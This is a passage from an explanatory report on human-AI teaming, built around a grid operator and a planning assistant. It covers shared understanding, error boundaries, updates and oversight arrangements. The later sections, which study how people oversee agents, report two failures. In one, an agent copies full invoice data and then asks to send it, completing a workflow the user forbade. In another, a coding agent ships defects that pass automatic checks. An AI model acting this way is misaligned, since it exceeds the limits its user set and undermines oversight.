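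| Establish what equipment is available | Knowing about late repairs | Needs help | Can | Hard: the assistant relies on the operator |
| Find a switching plan | Finding layouts that meet the N-1 rule | Can | Can, not always reliably | Optional: the assistant can find unfamiliar layouts |
| Choose between goals | Authority to accept a risk or pay for redispatch | Cannot | Can | Optional: the assistant can show what each plan costs |
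| Move the switches | Authority, and certainty that no crew is nearby | Cannot | Needs help | Hard: the operator relies on the substation crew |

The last row shows why a team should analyse more than the operator and the AI. The operator cannot switch safely without hearing from the crew. A full table would also have columns for the crew, power producers and neighbouring grid operators.

The team then turns the rows into requirements that someone can test. Take the row about available equipment, and suppose that the operator learns at 13:50 that a line will stay out of service. The operator must decide on redispatch by 13:55, so entering the news, recalculating and choosing a remedy all have to fit into five minutes. The requirements might be:

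- **Observability:** Every plan lists the equipment it assumes to be out of service, with the time of the latest update.
- **Predictability:** The assistant always withdraws plans that use a line the operator has marked as unavailable, and never restores them until the operator confirms the repair.
- **Directability:** The operator can mark a line as unavailable within 30 seconds, and the assistant produces new plans within two minutes.

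To test them, the team could run 20 late repairs in a simulator. The design fails if any plan that uses the missing line stays on the screen, or if any run exceeds either time limit. These figures, which are only examples, leave the operator two and a half minutes to choose.

The row about noticing the overload describes an optional dependency in both directions, so its requirements have to let each party make up for the other's failures:

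- **Observability:** If measurements from a substation stop arriving, the display marks every line whose forecast depends on them within five minutes.
- **Predictability:** The assistant raises an alert whenever a forecast passes a limit that the operators have set, so they know what it means when there is no alert.
- **Directability:** The operator can put any line under closer watch, and it stays there until the operator removes it.

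As a test, the team could cut off one substation's measurements without telling the operators. The display passes if it marks the right lines in time, but the whole arrangement passes only if the operators then check those lines themselves.

The table depends on accurate ratings. A team that overrates its assistant will see no need to support it, so counts from past cases are a better basis than opinion. Ratings also change with circumstances. An operator who forecasts well on a quiet afternoon may be unable to while handling another fault. The table also has no column for learning, so letting the assistant find every switching plan looks fine even though the operator would lose practice. The scale developed by Zinsli and colleagues would reveal this problem.

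### Evidence from a robotics competition

Johnson and colleagues offer the 2013 DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge as evidence for their method. In this contest, 26 teams from eight countries controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a slow, restricted connection. The robot had to drive a vehicle, walk over rough ground, and connect a hose and open a valve. The researchers' own team, from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, won with 52 of 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39.

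The team's controls for walking are an example of this method. The software proposed a series of footsteps and displayed them before the robot moved. The operator could then shift a single step without steering the whole walk.

In the final with real robots two years later, the institute's team came second. It scored the same eight points as the winner, KAIST from South Korea, but took about six minutes longer.

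These results show that a team could use the method under pressure to build a complicated system that worked very well, but not that the method was the reason. The teams also differed in their walking software, programming skill and experience, and nobody had the same team build a second system without the method. The robots' operators were engineers who knew how the software worked internally. In a control room, people who didn't build the tool would have to achieve the same coordination while handling many other duties.

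### Checklists

An interdependence analysis takes time and expertise, so several groups have tried to condense what researchers know into lists. One of the most detailed is the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), published by MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. It groups requirements under ten themes, including observability, predictability, directability, common ground, directing attention, exploring possible solutions and helping people judge when to trust the machine.

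In the guide's procedure, specialists interview at least three to five experienced people in each role, for about 90 minutes each. They sort their notes by theme and then adapt the general requirements to the system. For example, one general requirement is that people can enter information the algorithm did not originally account for. On the grid, this becomes the requirement about late repairs.

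Another requirement is that the machine must not stop operators from exceeding normal limits when they judge it necessary. An assistant that hid every plan above 100% of the N-1 limit would violate it.

Other entries need more work before anyone could test them. One, as worded, requires a machine to behave predictably "under all circumstances", which no test could show.

In *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics*, Morey, Walli and colleagues (2023) argue that forty years of research has had limited influence partly because designers could not readily use its language. They drew up ten requirements for machines and called them "partial and preliminary". Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo reviewed 120 articles and developed the requirements into fourteen heuristics, or rules of thumb. Eight practitioners tried an early version on five designs, and another 13 used a revised version to score two technologies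 each. Jalaeian and colleagues changed the wording in response to both groups' comments. This process can make the heuristics clearer, but it can't show that they lead to better decisions, and Jalaeian and colleagues call for tests of whether they work.

Only two of the fourteen heuristics concern explanations, one of how the machine works in general and one of its current decision. The other twelve include showing data in context, making mode changes clear, and letting people do more or less of the work as conditions change.

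One heuristic is to make technology no more assertive than necessary. Jalaeian and colleagues provide a scale of assertiveness that runs from showing nothing to taking control, with highlighting near the low end and recommending above it. The red marks in the cockpit experiment suggest that highlighting belongs higher.

The two lists differ most in what information they require machines to have about people. McDermott and colleagues want the machine to detect when an operator is overloaded, ask the operator questions, and recognise when it needs help. The fourteen heuristics deal mainly with what a display should show people, so a team that used them alone could design an excellent display that gives people no way to report a late repair.

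Jalaeian and colleagues also want people to be able to do the task, if necessary, without relying fully on the automation. Johnson's Coactive Design, by contrast, accepts a hard dependency on the machine as long as the design supports it. The stricter rule is achievable on the grid because operators can fall back on redispatch or a familiar layout. It would rule out arrangements in which the network is stable only while the software is running.

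Checklists are most useful for finding omissions. The interdependence table shows which needs matter for a particular task, and a team can then check MITRE's requirements for anything it has missed. The fourteen heuristics suit a quick review of an existing screen.

### The dispute over the word "team"

Klein and colleagues put "team player" in quotation marks, and researchers still disagree about whether the term should apply to machines. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wants designers to talk about powerful tools instead. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), his position is that "teammate" suggests shared agency and blurs responsibility, while "supertool" emphasizes human control and reliable results. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) also quotes his objection that the teammate metaphor leads designers to imitate human abilities and neglect what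 computers do distinctively well. Comparing thousands of network layouts, for instance, is useful because no human colleague could do it.

In *Can Robots Be Teammates?*, Groom and Nass (2007) compared robots with the requirements for successful human teams. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may distrust them and reject them as teammates. Sarkar (2023) also objects to the word "collaboration", because it credits the machine with the work of the people behind it, many of them poorly treated workers in the Global South.

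Defenders of the word "teammate" reply that team members need not be equals. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) notes that members of human teams also differ in capability, responsibility and authority, and argues that an AI teammate should not take control away from people. A regular and a senior operator at TenneT form such a team. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* also summarises critics' objection that advocates of the tool metaphor rely on examples much simpler than the demanding, parallel work that "teammate" is meant to describe.

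This reply works against the claim that calling people and AI a team must mean giving machines equal status, but it doesn't address the worry that people will misunderstand the word. Even researchers use "team" for very different things. Hughes and Habli sorted most of their 54 experiments into five types of team. In the largest type, with 18 experiments, an AI gives one person an answer and the person decides. In another, three or more people and AI systems do different jobs at the same time, such as flying an aircraft, navigating and taking photographs. In a third, a person and an AI play the same role in a video game. A finding about one type of team may not apply to the others.

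*Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* suggests "sidekick" as an alternative, arguing that the debate hides what practitioners need to know. But a new metaphor has the same weakness, because it still doesn't specify what each partner needs from the other.

The operator and the grid assistant have the same coordination needs whether the assistant is called a tool or a teammate. Unlike a hammer, the assistant recalculates its plan while someone is using it, so the operator has to know when the plan has changed. Calling it a tool will mislead designers if they conclude that it only needs to be easy to use. But a company can call it a tool and still carry out the whole interdependence analysis, which never uses the word "team". "Tool" is the safer word in job descriptions and accident reports, where "the team decided" could conceal that nobody with authority had considered the plan.

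## Building and maintaining shared understanding

An interdependence analysis shows what an operator and an assistant have to exchange, but the content of those exchanges changes all afternoon. Suppose both start from the same plan at 13:40. By 13:50 a repair has overrun, the operator has phoned a solar park to ask for a lower output, and the assistant is still refining a plan that no longer fits. To stay coordinated, they have to keep five things in step:

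| | The operator has to know | The software needs on record | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Which penalties the program minimises | That a hospital's supply comes first today | The plan is good by the wrong measure |
| **Present situation** | How old the assistant's data are | The late repair | The plan uses a line that is out of service |
| **Plan** | The next step and its deadline | That the operator has ruled out one substation | The assistant keeps refining an abandoned plan |
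| **Who does what** | Which lines the assistant is watching | Who may approve redispatch | Nobody is watching the neighbouring region |
| **Limits** | Where the assistant tends to fail | How many calls an operator can make before the deadline | The operator checks the wrong plans, or gets one too slow to carry out |

The partners don't need identical knowledge. An operator can work well without knowing how the program searches, as long as they know what assumptions it relies on and when to doubt its results.

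### Three terms and what each asks of a designer

**Shared mental models** are the lasting part of shared understanding. Team members have them when they understand the task and one another in compatible ways. They develop these models by training and working together, so a designer should provide opportunities for both, along with software that behaves consistently enough for people to learn what to expect.

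**Situation awareness** concerns the present and the near future, such as how heavily loaded a line is and whether clouds will soon reduce the load. A designer supports this awareness with a good display.

**Common ground** includes the knowledge that information is shared. The assistant may have the late repair on record, but an operator who can't see that it does has to check or report the repair again. The designer therefore has to provide confirmation that information is shared, as well as the information itself.

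The three affect one another. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes shared mental models as the main way team members align their awareness, because these models guide what people notice, how they interpret it and what they expect. An operator with a wrong mental model of the assistant can therefore misread an accurate display.

Mental models are also hard to measure. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) notes that researchers use interviews, drawings, rating scales and prediction tests, which rest on different assumptions and give results that are hard to compare. A prediction test, in which operators look at past cases and predict where the assistant will fail, is probably the most useful for a control room. Wrong beliefs about an assistant can cause harm. In one of the paper's examples, a programmer who wrongly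 believes that a coding agent can't read certain files may send sensitive data to an outside company.

### What the system is doing, and why it did it

*Supporting Human-AI Teams* (Endsley, 2023) treats transparency and explanation as separate ways to support people who work with AI. In a webinar, *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, the engineer Mica Endsley describes useful transparency as showing what the system is doing now and what it will do next. Explanation mostly covers what the system has already done, and its main purpose is to build mental models.

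A message that the assistant is recalculating from 13:45 data and will finish at 13:52 helps a grid operator immediately. An explanation of why the assistant passed over redispatch last Tuesday is more useful after the shift or in training, when the operator has time to learn from it.

This division helps designers decide what to put on a crowded screen, but some information, such as the list of lines a plan assumes to be in service, falls into both categories.

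### Grounding, step by step

People build common ground through a process that linguists and psychologists call *grounding*. Applied to a message about the late repair, it goes like this:

1. **Propose.** The operator writes that the crew is late and that "that line" must stay out until four.
2. **Question.** Two lines are under repair, so the assistant asks which one the operator means.
3. **Repair.** The operator names the line, which corrects the ambiguity.
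4. **Acknowledge.** The assistant marks the line as out of service until 16:00 on the network diagram. The operator sees the mark and moves on.

If the message is clear, the partners can skip the middle steps. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises the theory behind this, mainly from the psychologist Herbert Clark. People stop clarifying once they understand each other well enough for the purpose at hand, and they try to minimise their combined effort. It often takes less effort to say something rough and let the partner ask questions than to compose a perfect message, but this only works if the partner does ask.

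### How well language models do it

Early chat models rarely asked questions. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people in 300 conversations where one person taught English, gave emotional support or asked for donations. For each of that person's turns, GPT-3.5 wrote its own reply to the same conversation. Its replies were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a follow-up question, a clarifying question or a plain acknowledgement. It never asked a clarifying question in the emotional support or donation conversations.

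Experiments with other models suggested that part of the cause was preference training, which adjusts a model to give replies that people rate more highly. Raters may prefer replies that answer immediately over ones that ask a question. A prompt encouraging grounding made GPT-3.5 ask follow-up questions in 42% of its emotional support turns, compared with 28% for humans, but the model still asked for clarification in only about 1%. So telling a model to ask more questions can increase the number it asks without making it ask the ones that prevent misunderstandings.

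*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied logs of real chats. People corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a language model, compared with 3% in a dataset where a person played the assistant. After one correction or rephrasing, another became much more likely. The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the human assistants, whose tasks were different. The frequent corrections suggest a failure to maintain shared understanding, though the low rate of clarifying questions doesn't show one on its own.

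The same researchers built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in real chats. Depending on the message, a model should ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or just answer. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 chose correctly 23% of the time on average, below the 33% expected from choosing at random. They were right on 96% of the messages that needed only an answer, but on 2% of those that called for a question.

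RIFTS probably exaggerates the problem. It counts a direct answer to "What causes tailbone pain?" as a failure, although many people would want one before answering questions about themselves. It also draws on messages that earlier OpenAI models had trouble with, and newer tools may do better. Poelitz and colleagues mention that Microsoft's Copilot Researcher, a research assistant, asks clarifying questions before it starts.

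### A puzzle that requires common ground

Poelitz and colleagues designed a benchmark to test whether partners could act together, not only whether they used the right phrases. A "helper" sees a target pattern of four pieces. A "worker" has 24 similar-looking pieces and has to recreate the pattern from the helper's typed instructions. The four puzzles use the same four pieces in different arrangements, so the partners can agree on short names for the pieces and get faster.

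Forty people each worked on puzzles with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, as either the helper or the worker. In half of the pairs, the helper also received a picture of the worker's progress. Pairs with this shared view completed significantly more puzzles correctly, but neither group improved from one puzzle to the next.

When human pairs in earlier studies lacked the shared view, they talked more to make up for it. Pairs of a person and GPT-4.1 instead asked fewer questions and made fewer corrections. In one exchange, a person asked whether a piece was right, and the model replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece. In another, a person had the model rotate a piece, but in the next puzzle the model placed it the wrong way round again. People adapted more than the model did, for instance by using its ID numbers for the pieces.

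The study can't show how much of this was due to the AI, because it didn't include pairs of people doing the same task through the same chat window. It also tested only one model, with ten people in each combination of role and view. Still, a shared picture helped even when the conversation was poor, which is a useful hint for designers. A control room could apply this by using the operator's existing network diagram to mark everything the assistant has recorded.

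People also contribute to the problem. In an experiment cited by Poelitz and colleagues, people were less willing to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI. An operator may find it easier to abandon the assistant's plan than to correct it, which leaves the assistant working from the same misunderstanding.

### The objection that software understands nothing

A critic could object that "shared understanding" is only a metaphor when one partner is a program, and that the metaphor could encourage people to trust the program too much. Researchers largely accept that it is a metaphor. Shaikh and colleagues state that their terms describe the interaction and do not imply genuine understanding.

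*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2026) defines "understanding" operationally. An AI agent understands part of the work to the extent that it keeps representations of that part and acts in ways that fit the team's situation. The paper distinguishes between people's mental models, the machine's representations, and the observable compatibility of what people and the machine do.

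A team can test compatibility. If the operator reports that repairs to a line are running late, the next plan should avoid that line. A reply of "understood" isn't evidence, because a model can produce it without changing anything else. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) applies a similar standard to benchmarks. Its rubric gives full marks for common ground only to tests that score whether a system establishes, maintains or repairs common ground, not to tests that only require the system to remember what the user said.

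The definition avoids claims about the software's inner life, but it supports fewer predictions. If a colleague handles one late repair sensibly, an operator can expect them to do the same with a blocked road. Software that passes the repair test may still mishandle the blocked road, so the team has to test different kinds of news separately.

### Learning where the AI fails

Of the five things to share, the AI's limits matter most for deciding when to accept its advice. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the division between the cases an AI gets right and wrong its *error boundary*. The study tested what makes this boundary easy to learn, using an online game in which people and an AI called Marvin classified objects as defective or sound.

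Players saw an object's visible features, such as its colour, shape and size, along with Marvin's answer. They earned four cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. Pressing a "compute" button always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The researchers had assigned defects at random, so players could not learn to recognise them and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

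Players learned, but slowly. When Marvin failed on small circles, one player first avoided small red circles, then small blue ones, before realising that colour didn't matter. Players did worse when there were two kinds of failure (say, red squares and small circles) or when objects had more visible features. They hardly improved when Marvin was wrong on 85% of objects in the failure group and 15% of the others.

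A slightly less accurate AI can therefore be the better partner if its errors are easier to anticipate. For example, an operator can decide which plans to check if they know that plans are unreliable when a substation's measurements are missing, but not if they know only that 6% of plans are wrong.

The game made learning much easier than a control room does. Players found out immediately whether Marvin had been right, while an operator who rejects a plan may never learn whether it would have worked. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error, so it's unclear how well these results apply to language models, whose mistakes may follow no rule that people can see.

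Organisations therefore shouldn't leave people to learn this through experience. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. A grid company could sort past plans by conditions that operators can recognise, such as missing measurements or recent maintenance, and describe how the AI performed under each.

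### When a better version makes the pair worse

What people have learned about an AI can suddenly become wrong. Suppose an assistant proposes 1,000 plans and gets 900 right. All 100 errors occur when measurements are missing. The operators know this, so they work out those 100 cases by hand and accept the other 900 plans. They get 80 of the 100 right, so the operators and the assistant together get 980 right.

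An update then raises the assistant's accuracy to 940. It now handles missing measurements perfectly, but fails in 60 cases with strong wind. If nobody tells the operators, they carry on as before:

| | Assistant alone | Worked out by hand | Accepted from the assistant | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 900 | 80 of 100 right | 900 of 900 right | 980 |
| After the update | 940 | 80 of 100 right | 840 of 900 right | 920 |

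Although the assistant has improved by four percentage points, the pair now performs six points worse. If the 60 remaining errors had been among the cases with missing measurements, the operators' old habits would still have produced 980 correct plans.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this in the same game. Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. Players scored higher if the update introduced no new errors. If it introduced errors where Marvin had been reliable, they scored lower than players who got no update, because they had to relearn when Marvin failed.

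The researchers measure an update's *compatibility* as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the grid example, this is 840 out of 900, or 93%. When they retrained models that predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, accuracy improved but compatibility was only 40–76%. Those figures may be unusually low because the researchers increased the training data from 200 examples to 5,000, a much bigger change than most updates. The grid example also shows that a high score is little reassurance if the new errors are all where people have stopped checking.

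Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty for new errors during training:

Training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ (lambda) makes the new version more compatible. Bansal and colleagues found that they could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but that further gains reduced accuracy considerably.

A grid company that rents a language model can't retrain it this way, and may have less warning of changes. Lou and colleagues point out that an AI agent's behaviour can also shift when somebody changes its instructions or gives it new tools or memory of past sessions. The company can still run the old and new versions on the same saved cases, pick out the new errors and look for a condition they share that operators would recognise.

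People who work with an AI system need to be told how an update has changed it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research showing that people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and evidence that simply announcing an update can help restore trust after a failure. But an announcement that restores trust without identifying where the new version fails could make matters worse. A warning such as "Check plans yourself in strong wind" would be more useful than "now 94% accurate".

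### Work that lasts days or weeks

In longer projects, a document can stay the same while the work changes. A maintenance plan filed on Monday may be unchanged on Friday, even though the crew has since found a second fault and agreed by phone on a new order of repairs. People may remember the call, but an AI agent that reads only the file will act on Monday's plan.

Lindley and colleagues studied this problem in three settings during 2026:

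- **A scientific team** kept its notes, data definitions and specifications in a shared store for people and AI agents. It also had an agent ask structured questions before starting an analysis. One question drew three different answers from three team members, which exposed a disagreement they hadn't noticed. But much of the discussion that settled such questions never reached the agent's records, so later colleagues could see what the team had done without knowing why.
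- **A machine-learning team** rebuilt its understanding in regular meetings. Between meetings, members who believed they had the same objective drifted towards different interpretations of it. Agents increased the amount of code and analysis, which made it harder for anyone to keep up.
- **The researchers' own team** stored its goals, specifications and 186 meeting transcripts where agents could read them. Its agents consulted the written goals first, even when the team's thinking had moved on.

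From these cases and earlier research, Lindley and colleagues derive a cycle of *build, act, drift, rebuild*. The partners establish enough understanding to begin, then act on it. Their interpretations diverge, and they renew their understanding before the difference does harm. Some differences need no repair, but repair is important at "consequential moments", when someone is about to act on a record that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread.

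They draw eight implications for design. Applied to a line that is out of service for two weeks, these might look as follows:

| Design implication | During the outage |
|---|---|
| Support interpretation as well as retrieval | The plan shows what has changed since engineers approved it |
| Make roles, expertise and checking duties clear | It names the person who must check the assistant's switching sequence |
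| Show uncertainty and keep useful disagreement | Two engineers' estimates of the finishing date both stay visible |
| Record reasons, selectively | The file says why the team rejected a shorter outage |
| Make clarification and feedback part of the work | The assistant asks whether a storm warning changes the plan |
| Maintain the team's conventions | Someone notices that crews have stopped updating their finishing times |
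| Show the status of the work selectively | A delay alerts only the people it affects |
| Rebuild understanding before consequential actions | The operator and the crew leader confirm the current plan before reconnecting the line |

Nobody has tested whether teams that follow this framework do better. The studies were small, with four people in the scientific team and seven in the machine-learning team, and the researchers used AI to help with the analysis. All three settings involved office work with software agents, where people can usually correct a mistake more easily than on a power grid. Outdated documents and forgotten reasons are also problems for teams without AI.

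The framework is still a reasonable guide to what to watch for, particularly because the obvious alternative, giving agents more to read, looks weak. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which context files, which tell agents about a project, raised running costs without generally improving the agents' success.

### What the AI should know about the person

Most research on shared understanding focuses on what people know about the AI. The assistant also needs information on what the operator has decided, already knows, and has the authority to do, and on whether this is a bad moment to interrupt. Otherwise it may explain the N-1 rule to a senior operator, or interrupt an urgent call with a minor improvement to a plan.

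The operator can supply this information, or the software can infer it from the operator's behaviour. Shaikh and colleagues built a simple version of such inference for RIFTS. They trained a program to predict from a user's message whether the user would later need to correct, clarify or extend the conversation. They then used its predictions to control when a small Llama model asked questions. The model scored 54%, more than twice the average of the models without this help.

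That result provides little evidence about whether users benefit. The researchers had used similar predictions to select the test's messages, which favours the method. They also measured whether the model asked questions, not whether people got better answers. Other evidence is also preliminary. Lindley and colleagues cite a prototype that gives people and AI a common picture of what each can do, and a program that infers mismatched mental models in simulated healthcare teams.

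A serious objection is that an assistant may infer a person's needs or preferences wrongly. Shaikh's prediction program scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it often misjudged what a person would need. Errors can also reinforce themselves. If an assistant infers that an operator prefers switching, it may stop showing redispatch as an option. The operator then chooses switching from the remaining options, and the software treats that choice as further evidence of the preference. Lou and colleagues warn that an agent's outputs may come to depend on inferred preferences instead of stated ones, and that its memory can carry this influence into later work.

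Inference also requires surveillance. To judge whether an operator is busy, software might record their clicks, calls and eye movements, and a manager could use the same records to assess staff. Operators who expect this may hide their uncertainty from the assistant, making its picture of them less accurate. Asking people directly also carries some risk. Shaikh and colleagues note that more questions can lead users to disclose sensitive information, and that someone could use the same techniques to manipulate them.

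These objections are stronger against profiles of people than against records of the task. The assistant can work with the operator's decisions, permissions and reported repairs, all of which the operator can see and correct, and it can delete most of them once they no longer apply. Operators can press a "not now" button to show that they are busy, without having their eyes tracked. If a company does have the assistant infer how busy someone is, it should limit the use of those inferences to choices where a wrong guess does little harm, such as holding back a routine message for two minutes. A warning that the deadline for redispatch is approaching should appear however busy the operator seems.

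## Giving people control they can use in time

A warning that a deadline is approaching helps only if the operator can still act on it. A grid company's procedures may give the operator formal authority to reject any plan and stop any switching sequence, but using that authority also requires enough knowledge, enough time and working controls.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, drew on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to work out when a person overseeing an AI can reduce its risks. They propose four conditions:

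- **Causal power.** The person can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option", and so is a right to object that everyone ignores.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough to see that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it. They don't need to understand everything about the system.
- **Self-control.** The person can make a decision and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or so bored that their mind wanders, cannot.
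- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk. A recruiter who must find the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness may have conflicting aims.

Sterz and colleagues don't list time as a separate condition because they treat time pressure as weakening the others. A person with a few seconds to read a warning may not understand it, and a person who can override a decision only for a split second has no real power over it. In a control room, it is more practical to ask separately whether the operator knows that action is needed, understands enough to choose an action, and has the means, the time and the willingness to carry it out. If each of these five conditions held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, the operator could act in only 59%.

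Later work has mostly extended these conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) found that the conditions fit the results of workshops on interface design, and added principles for making the overseer's job motivating. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm, which it calls handover, error detection and synergy. Error detection depends on detectable errors, an overseer who can recognise them, and interventions that work.

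In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed Python tasks with an AI coding agent. They could read, edit and run the code, and moved on when they were satisfied. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. They had the power and time to correct the defect, but no sign that they needed to act.

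Participants fixed 28 of these 71 silent defects. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They could have looked longer, but nothing on the screen indicated which tasks needed it.

### A time budget for the overloaded line

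Suppose that on another afternoon, an operator has to relieve a line by 14:30. Switching takes 12 minutes because a crew must first leave the substation, so the operator must decide by 14:18. The assistant raises an alert at 14:10, but the operator needs five minutes to understand the problem and four to check a plan, so they aren't ready to decide until 14:19, one minute too late.

In general, usable control requires:

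Time of alert + time to understand + time to check ≤ deadline − time the action takes

The company can change any of these terms:

| Change | Ready to decide | Last time to decide | Minutes to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14:19 | 14:18 | −1 |
| The alert comes at 14:04 | 14:13 | 14:18 | 5 |
| The assistant has already simulated the plans, so checking takes one minute | 14:16 | 14:18 | 2 |
| A solar park has agreed to cut its output within three minutes | 14:19 | 14:27 | 8 |

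These changes have drawbacks. Earlier alerts rest on less certain forecasts, so more of them will be false alarms, and operators may learn to ignore them. Prepared plans go out of date, so the screen has to show which measurements they used. The company has to negotiate the cut in the solar park's output in advance and pay for it. But the cut can also serve as a safe fallback that the software triggers automatically if nobody has relieved the line by 14:27, which protects the line even when the operator is busy elsewhere.

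The company should plan for slow cases as well as average ones. If a difficult overload takes eight minutes to understand and six to check, even the 14:04 alert leaves no spare time. If alerts for two lines arrive together at 14:10, an operator who handles them in turn will reach the second decision at 14:28. A faster AI would help little, because the operator's work takes up most of the nine minutes needed for each alert.

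### Four arrangements for control

| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Says yes or no | Nothing happens | The person approves out of habit |
| Veto within a time limit | Objects before time runs out | The action goes ahead | Time runs out before the person has understood |
| Supervision with intervention | Watches and steps in | The system carries on | The person notices too late, or takes over unprepared |
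| Limits set in advance | Decides what the system may do | The system acts within the limits | The limits don't fit the case |

Much of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Programmers can usually undo mistakes more easily than grid operators can, but they also have to choose between checking every step and letting the software work.

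### Approval before each action

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

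An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check had allowed, so requiring commands to pass both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these results to justify making its automatic check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had no projects of their own to lose, so real developers may be more careful. Even so, the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

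*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work with users' files and found that weak user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effects clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. It suggests that approval requests should show whether an action can be undone.

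Better information does help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless until someone connects them to earlier steps. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and then asks to send the file. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't see the problem if the request shows only the last step.

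Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

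More information clearly reduced unsafe approvals. The further gain from arranging it by consequence could be chance, since each group had only 20 people. But the idea suits the grid, where an assistant might ask to open several switches in turn. An operator learns much more from "Opening switch 7 would leave the hospital on a single line" than from "Open switch 7?" At 33 seconds each, though, ten approvals would take five and a half minutes, which is longer than the operator in the example has.

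An alternative is to ask people to approve fewer, larger decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that ask people to approve a whole plan, or interrupt them only when the agent tries to go beyond a protected area. Some also let people edit an action before approving it. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. They may reject a plan because they want something else rather than because they have found a danger, but they are evidently reading it. A grid operator could likewise approve a switching sequence once, and approve again only if conditions change.

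### Veto within a time limit

With a veto, the assistant acts unless the operator objects. Suppose it announces a switching plan at 14:10 and will start at 14:18. The operator still needs nine minutes to check the plan, so the switching begins before they finish. If the assistant had needed approval, the same delay would have left the line overloaded. Whether a veto is better than approval therefore depends on whether an unchecked action or no action is more dangerous.

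When nobody objects, the record also doesn't show whether the operator agreed with the plan or missed it while on the phone to a substation. Direct evidence on timed vetoes is scarce, so a company that wants to use one should measure how long its operators take to find a fault in a plan. It should also use the veto only for actions that operators can reverse.

### Supervision with intervention

As people gain experience with an AI agent, they seem to move from approving its actions towards supervising its work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code work without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still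 supervise Claude Code, but in a different way.

That is plausible, but the figures don't measure whether people interrupt at the right moments. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). The stakes were also low. In a separate sample of actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

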